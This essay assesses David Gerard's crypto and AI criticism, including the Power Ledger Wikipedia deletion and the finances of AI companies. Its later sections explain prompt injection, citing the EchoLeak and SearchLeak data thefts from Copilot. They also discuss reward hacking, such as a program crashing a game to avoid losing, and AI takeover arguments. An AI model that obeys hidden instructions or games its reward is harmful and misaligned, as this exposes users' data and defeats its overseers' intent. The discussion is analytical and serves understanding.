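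Central banks were hostile to the original plan for Libra but did not reject everything in it. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said in September 2020 that assets such as Bitcoin were "fundamentally unsuited to the world of payments". He thought a global stablecoin might be useful to shoppers if regulators held it to the same standards as commercial bank money and it began with one currency instead of a mixture. Gerard reported the speech approvingly, as a precise list of what Libra would have to do. Other central banks studied issuing their own digital money. Australia's saw no need to issue it to the public because the country's payment systems already worked well.

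By then Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had left the association. It redesigned Libra around single-currency coins and renamed it Diem in December 2020. By August 2021 Gerard's site was reporting that Facebook was abandoning the project. In early 2022 the association, which had never issued a coin to the public, sold what remained to Silvergate, a Californian bank, for about $200 million.

Gerard was right about Libra, though the project was already in retreat when he predicted its end in November 2020. Other companies' dollar stablecoins grew very large, and in July 2025 the United States passed a law to regulate their issuers. Governments objected to a new world currency under Facebook's influence, but some have tolerated private digital dollars.

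### Reception, and the problem of the price

The first book had sold about 9,000 copies by 2019, a good result for a self-published finance book. Sue Halpern in *The New York Review of Books* called it "a sober riposte to all the upbeat forecasts about cryptocurrency". Martin Walker, in the *LSE Business Review*, considered it the first real attack on the whole movement, and the BBC called it "a very convincing takedown of the whole phenomenon". *Techno-hype part 2.5* (2018), a blog post on the failings of several blockchain systems, called the book excellent. In March 2021 Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short* for betting against American mortgages, shared Gerard's description of NFTs (blockchain tokens sold as collectibles) as "magic beans" from "crypto grifters".

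The book had lucky timing. The BBC praised it in December 2017, days after Bitcoin reached nearly $20,000, and within a year the price had fallen by more than 80 per cent. But even at its lowest in that crash, a bitcoin cost more than when the book came out in July 2017.

The main objection to Gerard's work on cryptocurrency is that readers who took his advice missed one of the best investments of the period. Someone who spent $100 on Bitcoin at $6, when he began mocking it, would have had about 16.7 coins, worth roughly $1.7 million when the price first passed $100,000 in December 2024.

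Gerard answers that a high price does not show that something is useful. In 2020 he argued that people trade cryptocurrency only to end up with more dollars. He is right about the logic, and some good evidence supports him on Bitcoin as money. El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021 and in early 2025 stopped requiring businesses to accept it. Stablecoins are a better counterexample, since people in countries with unreliable currencies use them to hold and send dollars.

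The answer works less well for a writer who also warned people against buying. Buyers care about the price, and Bitcoin has survived several crashes that its critics thought would end it. Gerard could rightly say that most people don't buy at $6 and hold for thirteen years, and that many bought near a peak or lost coins they kept on an exchange, but the price still matters.

His record on specific predictions is mixed. He was broadly right about business blockchains, Libra and the danger of exchanges. In September 2020 he also warned that decentralised finance (DeFi), which offers lending and trading through smart contracts, was a repeat of the 2017 craze for new coins. Many DeFi products later collapsed. In the same post he theorised that there would be no popular cryptocurrency bubble in 2021, because bored people at home during the pandemic had bought shares instead. Bitcoin rose from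 around $11,000 at the time of the post to nearly $69,000 in November 2021.

Much of this commentary appeared on his subscriber-supported news site, which he named after the first book. In 2023 Gerard ran a series there called "Crypto collapse", covering the bankruptcies and prosecutions that followed the failure of FTX. The companies in those posts had failed, but the market as a whole recovered and reached new records. In September 2023 he was already writing about the industry's pivot to AI.

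### The deletion of the Power Ledger article

The cryptocurrency press instead accuses Gerard of using Wikipedia against an industry he attacked for a living. Its best-known example is Power Ledger, an Australian company whose blockchain lets households trade solar electricity. Cacioli (2020), in *Power Ledger Wikipedia Page Removed By Biased Crypto-Hating Wiki Editor David Gerard*, called him an "anti-crypto zealot" who had dismissed some of Australia's leading newspapers to get his way. Cacioli's outlet serves the cryptocurrency industry, as do the larger sites Cointelegraph and Decrypt, and has an interest in how Wikipedia treats it. The article is also careless, giving Wikipedia's age as nine years instead of nineteen.

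The headline is wrong about who removed the page. *Article alerts/Archive 1*, a log of deletion proposals kept by Wikipedia's WikiProject Cryptocurrency, lists Gerard as nominating the article on 23 July 2020 and another administrator, Vanamonde93, as deleting it on 25 August. A different editor had proposed deletion in January 2019, but that discussion ended without agreement. The 2020 closing statement called the discussion "extremely messy" but found a consensus for deletion because editors had "convincingly rebutted" the sources.

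Gerard argued that the coverage was "promotional churnalism", lightly rewritten press releases about things that had never happened. An opponent replied that *The Hindu*, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and the others were clearly reliable, and that wishing they had higher standards was no argument for deletion. Gerard pointed to Wikipedia's standard for companies, which requires coverage independent of the company. He had the better case here, because coverage that repeats a company's press release isn't independent, even in a good newspaper. But six months earlier he had told editors that an article with solid mainstream press sources would survive, which the Power Ledger article shows was too simple.

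He also overstated the facts. On the day of the deletion, Power Ledger's representatives were due to speak at a webinar about "real applications deployed around the world". The programme, *Innovations for a decentralised renewable-powered system* (2020), came from Malaysia's sustainable energy authority (SEDA) and the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). A company's own talk is weak evidence and would not justify a Wikipedia article, but this one makes it hard to believe that nothing had ever happened.

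Gerard's next step is harder to defend. On 3 September he told readers of his news site that an Australian Senate committee had praised Power Ledger, "whose article just got deleted from Wikipedia", and that the only genuine coverage had called it a scam. He linked to the discussion but did not mention that he had started it and asked for the deletion, so readers would naturally take the deletion as an independent judgment on the company.

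The wider charge is weaker than the crypto press suggests. Cryptocurrency promoters were a real problem on Wikipedia, and editors unanimously backed special sanctions for articles on the subject. In 2018 Gerard exposed the Request Network project's false claim that it had a partnership with Wikipedia. The Signpost's *In the media* (2020) reported that somebody had repeatedly removed criticism from the article on the head of Ripple, a payments company with its own cryptocurrency. The *Financial Times* suspected a Ripple employee.

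Gerard opened 32 formal deletion discussions between 2018 and 2023, according to the log. Of these, 28 ended in deletion and two ended with the article being kept. Another editor, Ysangkok, opened more than that in the second half of 2020. Gerard's success rate suggests that other editors mostly agreed with his choices. He also acknowledged that the strict rule on sources, which excluded cryptocurrency news sites, worked against him because he earned money writing for some of them. Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest rule covers people who own a coin, and it would be odd to extend it to everyone who opposes cryptocurrency.

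The same log supports a better criticism that Cacioli missed. In January 2020 Gerard wrote that he had no "special powers" over the subject and was just another editor. Yet he later closed at least five cryptocurrency deletion discussions as an administrator, judging the consensus himself. Four ended in deletion, including the one on R3, a prominent business-blockchain company. Another concerned Mykola Udianskyi, apparently the man whose article, under the Russian form of his name, Gerard had nominated for deletion in 2020. The consensus may have been obvious each time, but any of several hundred other administrators could have closed the discussions.

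## Pivot to AI and the case against the AI industry

Gerard's criticism of AI grew directly out of his cryptocurrency writing, and he still treats the two industries as one story.

### Amy Castor and the start of the site

Amy Castor is a journalist who has written for *Foreign Policy*, *MIT Technology Review*, the trade site CoinDesk and other publications. She says in *About Me* that she wrote hundreds of stories on cryptocurrency. She followed some companies for years, including the failed Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX and the stablecoin issuer Tether. She and Gerard recorded a podcast about Tether in July 2021, and by 2023 they were writing a crypto newsletter together.

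Their first joint essay on AI came out on 3 June 2023. In a comment under Freethought Blogs' *The AI hype machine might be in trouble* (2023), Gerard said that half the crypto blogs "were trying unconvincing pivots to AI", so the pair thought it might be fun to do the same. He added that he also got to "get stuck into the LessWrong rationalists". The pair's essay ended with a promise to return to crypto next time. They published a second AI essay in September and more over the following months.

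The separate site opened on 22 June 2024. Two days later Gerard announced it to his crypto readers as "Web 3 Is Going Great, but it's AI", a reference to a website that catalogues cryptocurrency disasters. Castor has since retired and says Gerard carries on the site they launched together. The date she stopped is unclear. Stilgherrian, an Australian podcaster, introduced Gerard as the newsletter's co-editor in October 2024. By February 2026, in *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard*, Stilgherrian called Gerard its producer.

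Gerard posted to *Pivot to AI* every day in June 2025, but had settled on weekdays by spring 2026. He turns the posts into short videos and podcast episodes, typically three to eight minutes long, and lists his sources under each. The podcast feed had 333 episodes by April 2026. *Pivot to AI*'s slogan is "It can't be that stupid, you must be prompting it wrong." Readers pay for the work through Patreon and Ko-fi, and he also sells shirts and mugs and earns commission on Amazon links. This keeps him independent of AI companies, though his income comes from people who presumably enjoy seeing them mocked.

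### "AI is still Crypto 2"

In the June essay, Castor and Gerard (2023) called AI "the same grift" as crypto, and "frequently the same grifters". Their examples were mostly investors. Sequoia Capital, which had published and then deleted a glowing profile of Sam Bankman-Fried, was now promoting AI, and the crypto fund Paradigm had broadened its focus to include AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also had a cryptocurrency project, Worldcoin, that scanned people's eyes.

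In their September essay, Castor and Gerard (2023) also discussed cryptocurrency miners. Ethereum's move away from mining had left its miners with large numbers of graphics cards, which can also run AI calculations. Hive Blockchain, a Canadian mining company, moved into AI and dropped "Blockchain" from its name. Adding the word had been fashionable in 2017, when shares in Long Island Iced Tea rose 394 per cent after the company became Long Blockchain.

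Gerard still holds this view. In February 2026 he summed up a post about an AI bot on the code-sharing site GitHub with the line "AI is still Crypto 2." That month he was a guest on Better Offline's *Hater Season* (2026), a podcast presented by the AI critic Ed Zitron, and discussed Gas Town, a system of AI agents that supervise other AI agents. Steve Yegge, a former Google engineer, had built it. A crypto promoter launched a token named after Gas Town, Yegge publicised the token, and it fell to zero after he had made about $300,000. "They finally found a revenue stream for AI and the answer is fraud," Gerard said, though he specified that Yegge was not himself the scammer.

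The overlap is real, but it is better evidence about investors than about the product. Venture capital funds move to whatever is raising money, and would have moved to AI whether or not it worked. A reader who used image-recognition software at work made roughly this objection under the June 2023 essay, saying that AI was overhyped but "actually works and does useful things", unlike blockchain. Someone, apparently Gerard, replied "oh yeah, there's interesting stuff that works", and wished people would call it something other than AI. This concedes a lot, because Gerard can suggest a database in place of a blockchain but has no such substitute to offer for software that recognises images or drafts code.

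### The financial argument

In September 2026 Gerard gave an interview to 1/200, a New Zealand politics podcast. According to the host's summary in 1/200's *The AI Scam and the Coming Crash*, he was "at pains to stress" that AI is more a financial and economic story than a technical one. In the host's account, large language models, unlike some related technology, are "not a viable industry", and the people behind them are prolonging the boom to sell worthless shares before it ends.

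The argument starts from how venture capital works. A fund buys part of a private company and makes money only when it sells that stake, usually when the company lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it. In 2023 Castor and Gerard could see no obvious way for AI investors to cash out "beyond finding a greater fool". Gerard continued this argument in posts from the spring of 2026. On 3 March he described OpenAI's "$110b" funding round as $25 billion "and some promises". On 3 April he wrote that nobody wanted OpenAI's shares on the secondary market, where investors trade stakes in unlisted companies. In the report he cited for this, Bloomberg also described strong demand for shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

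On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record ("Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", Associated Press, November 2026). It ended the first day worth about $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below $83 within a week, but on 4 December they were about 45 per cent above that price ("OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...", Fortune, December 2026). Early investors in Anthropic now have a public market to sell into, so the 2023 doubt about an exit was wrong in their case. Gerard could say that the public has turned out to be the greater fool, but a sound company would have listed too, so the listing alone doesn't show whether Anthropic is sound.

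Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (November 2026) gives figures from a securities filing. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It had an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3 cents for each dollar of revenue, after an operating profit the quarter before. In September 2023, Gerard and Castor had written that the real use of language models was "overwhelmingly" to produce spam and that end users did not want AI products. Anthropic's revenue counts against both claims, since spammers do not plausibly account for $17 billion in three months.

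The headline net loss of $23.3 billion is weak evidence for Gerard's case, because most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). Other parts of the filing support him better. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing fast, and growth had already slowed from about 144 per cent in one quarter to about 47 per cent in the next. The company mainly blamed its operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, which fits Gerard's complaint that the computing costs too much.

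The share price depends on the same assumption. A value of $1.75 trillion is about 26 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Another year of growth at 47 per cent a quarter would reduce that multiple to between five and six. If growth stopped now, the price would be very hard to justify.

The source of the revenue also matters. In 2023 Castor and Gerard described the typical AI start-up as a business that sends queries to OpenAI. On *Better Offline* Gerard called the money people spend on agents a "wealth transfer" from one set of Silicon Valley idiots to another. If much of Anthropic's revenue comes from start-ups funded by investors, it would shrink as soon as the investment did. This seems to be the most serious version of his case. Testing it would require a breakdown of revenue by how customers are funded, which the total figure does not provide.

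Gerard's own cost calculations are less persuasive. He said that someone spending $300 a day on an AI assistant would spend about $110,000 a year and could hire a person instead. The multiplication is right, but $300 was the highest daily figure he had seen, and most users pay far less.

"Not a viable industry" is therefore too strong a description of a business that has already made a quarterly operating profit. It is fair to ask whether the industry can pay for everything it has ordered, and the filing does not show whether it can.

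### How bad a crash would be

Gerard expects the AI boom to end very badly. According to the 1/200 summary, he predicts "more" than a recession and advises listeners to start helping the people around them. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Pivot to AI* lists the tagline of his 28 September 2025 post as "Great Depression 2: Depress Harder". The post drew on an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI companies would need $2 trillion in new revenue to pay for their expansion.

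Gerard has been more careful about predicting when the AI bubble will end than his critics might expect. An August 2025 post was headlined "we think the AI bubble keeps going until 2027", and nothing had contradicted this by December 2026. His earlier hints were less accurate. Castor and Gerard wrote in September 2023 that the technology was "running out of steam", and the title of an April 2024 post described the money as running out too, but investors have put in vastly more since.

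People with no connection to Gerard share some of the worry. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes an accounting effect that could make a fall worse. Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia own stakes in AI companies, and when those stakes rise in value, they report the gain as income, although nobody has paid them anything. By the blog's account, these gains inflated the quarterly earnings of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, by about 12 per cent in early 2026, and without them earnings growth would have been close to its five-year average of 16 per cent. Higher earnings support higher share prices, which support higher values for the stakes. If OpenAI had to raise money at a lower valuation, the owners would have to report losses, which would push down share prices and the value of the stakes.

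Even supporters of the industry have conceded part of the case against it. INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government loan guarantee might be needed to fund the company's investments. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, responded that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. The Globe and Mail's *Why the bursting of the AI bubble would be a much more worrisome event than many people think* warns that damage to the world economy would be widespread, partly because heavy federal debt would limit the American government's response.

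A depression needs more than a fall in share prices, though. UnHerd makes the standard point that the worst financial crises come from too much debt, and suggests that borrowing to fund AI could be the equivalent of the subprime mortgages behind the 2008 crash. The risk of a depression depends more on the amount of that borrowing, and on whether banks would have to absorb the losses, than on anything about chatbots. Gerard has good reason to predict a recession if the investment stops, but to predict anything worse he would have to show that lenders are exposed on the scale of 2008.

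### Whether the products work

The financial argument doesn't require the technology to fail. UnHerd draws a comparison with the dotcom crash, in which the bubble burst but the internet businesses carried on. Investors can overpay for something excellent, and an industry can lose money on a product people want. When Gerard summarised his position in September 2026, he put finance first, but most of his daily posts are about problems with the software.

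In September 2023, Castor and Gerard wrote, "Always put functionality first." They argued that policy-makers and academics debate the ethics of AI systems on the assumption that the systems do what their sellers claim, when someone should first find out whether they work. They gave the example of Facebook's assistant M, for which people secretly answered over 70 per cent of queries. This is good advice, and *Pivot to AI* has covered plenty of cases where nobody followed it. In October 2025, Gerard wrote about a refund by Deloitte's Australian firm to the government for a report written with ChatGPT and, a few days earlier, about AI marking errors that affected hundreds of school essays in Massachusetts. He also tries products himself, and described Google's video generator Veo 3 as "impressive demo, unusable results".

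The method suffers from selection bias, since a writer who needs one failure every weekday will find it in any industry this large. Hundreds of episodes show that there are many failures, but not how often the products fail.

His best technical criticism is that chatbots cannot reliably tell instructions from data. He explained on *Better Offline* that an ordinary program keeps the two separate, and has a serious security hole if data can get into the instructions. A chatbot reads both as one stream of text, so somebody can hide a command in an email, and an assistant that reads the email may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection. Gerard cited researchers who had found 14 ways to use it against Google's Gemini when connected to household devices. He had come to discuss OpenClaw, a program that gives a chatbot access to its owner's email and social media accounts, and said he could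 not "think of a single aspect of this thing that's a good idea."

He called the problem "absolutely unsolvable". No one has proved that, but the problem has persisted. In June 2025 he wrote about EchoLeak, an attack that used an email to extract secrets from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A year later, the show notes for Pivot to AI (2026) listed another flaw, SearchLeak, that let attackers take data from the same product.

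His claims about what AI can do at its best have aged much worse. The June 2023 essay called ChatGPT "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete" and added, "Really, that's all that it is." On 8 June 2025, Gerard drew on a paper by Apple researchers to write that "reasoning" models "fail hard if they actually have to think", with the tagline "Anything outside their training."

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page proof that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space around while respecting addition and scaling. The question was whether every such rule, on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space and with a limit on how far it can stretch things, must keep some smaller part of the space inside itself. The proof shows that the answer is no by constructing a rule that has no such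 part. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

No training text could have contained the answer, because nobody knew it. The model may have recombined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too, and if recombination counts as staying within training, a limit on what models can do "outside their training" no longer rules anything out. Gerard also tends to discount praise for AI from people who profit from it or get early access to it, which is reasonable for a demonstration or a blog post but gives no reason to doubt a proof that a computer has checked line by line.

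Software is closer to his usual subject. On *Better Offline* he ridiculed programmers who let AI write code they never read. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust", Jarred Sumner (July 2026) described how one engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's model, moved the Bun project's roughly 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. After that, "the products don't work" is no longer a defensible summary. This was a favourable case for AI, though, because the old version showed what the new one had to do, and it does not show that Yegge was wise to ignore his own code.

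Gerard had no known response to the invariant subspace proof as of 5 December, when it was only three days old. He could fairly reply that proving theorems does not bring in the money to pay for data centres, and that he had always accepted that the technology "is interesting and does things", in the words of the 2023 essay. Both replies would return the argument to money, where his case is stronger.

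### Extinction warnings

Gerard's view of AI doom has two parts, which critics sometimes conflate. He thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky is wrong but honest, and he accuses the AI companies and their funders of self-interest. The June 2023 essay is rude about Yudkowsky's qualifications and describes his Machine Intelligence Research Institute as one "that does almost no research", but it also says he is "not a charlatan" and "means every word he says".

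The main target is Altman. In 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could threaten humanity's existence and asked for large providers to be required to hold licences. Around the same time he warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if he disliked the European Union's rules. Castor and Gerard concluded that he wanted regulation of an imaginary danger, written to keep out competitors, instead of regulation of actual harm. As an example of actual harm, they cited an American eating disorders charity that replaced its helpline workers with a chatbot four days after the workers unionised, and the chatbot gave callers damaging advice.

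They made a similar charge against the Center for AI Safety, which had published a one-sentence statement, signed by many well-known researchers, ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Castor and Gerard traced about 90 per cent of the centre's money to Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman had helped to fund Moskovitz's later company.

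He has continued to take this position. In August 2025 he published "AI doomsday and AI heaven: live forever in AI God". On 2 April 2026 a headline called Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, an "AI doomsday crank", and the tagline described Microsoft's Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", a phrase from its terms of use.

The suspicion of Altman is reasonable, since a licence requirement burdens a newcomer more than it burdens OpenAI. It fits Yudkowsky badly, as Gerard partly admits. Castor and Gerard joked that nobody should take Altman at his word and "shut down OpenAI immediately", but Yudkowsky does want that. His 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. No AI company could profit from such a rule. The source of a warning's funding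 is a reason to check the warning carefully, but it cannot make the warning false.

The fullest reply from people who take the risk seriously is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, they argue that nobody knows how to make an advanced AI's actions match human interests, so if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques like today's, it will act on aims that nobody chose, and people will not survive. Pointing out that today's chatbots make stupid mistakes does not answer this argument, because it is about a machine that does not exist yet.

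Castor and Gerard's treatment of a famous false story illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. In 2023 the press reported that an American military drone had killed its operator in a simulation because he kept stopping it from destroying targets. Castor and Gerard rightly pointed out that no such simulation had taken place, but they also thought the scenario made no sense: "Why would you program your AI that way in the first place?" Yudkowsky's side would answer that nobody would do so deliberately, but that developers reward a system for results and it may find a way to get the reward that they did not foresee. A reader made this point in the comments, citing a list of real cases such as a program that learned to crash a game so that it could not lose. The reader also thought that somebody would notice such behaviour during training and not release the system.

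That last remark is a better objection to Yudkowsky than most of what the essay says about him. Crashing a game is a long way from killing everyone, and his argument holds only if people miss or ignore the warning signs at every stage. Castor and Gerard granted that an AI takeover "is not impossible" and said only that the technology was not "within a million miles" of it, an estimate they based on a chatbot from 2023.
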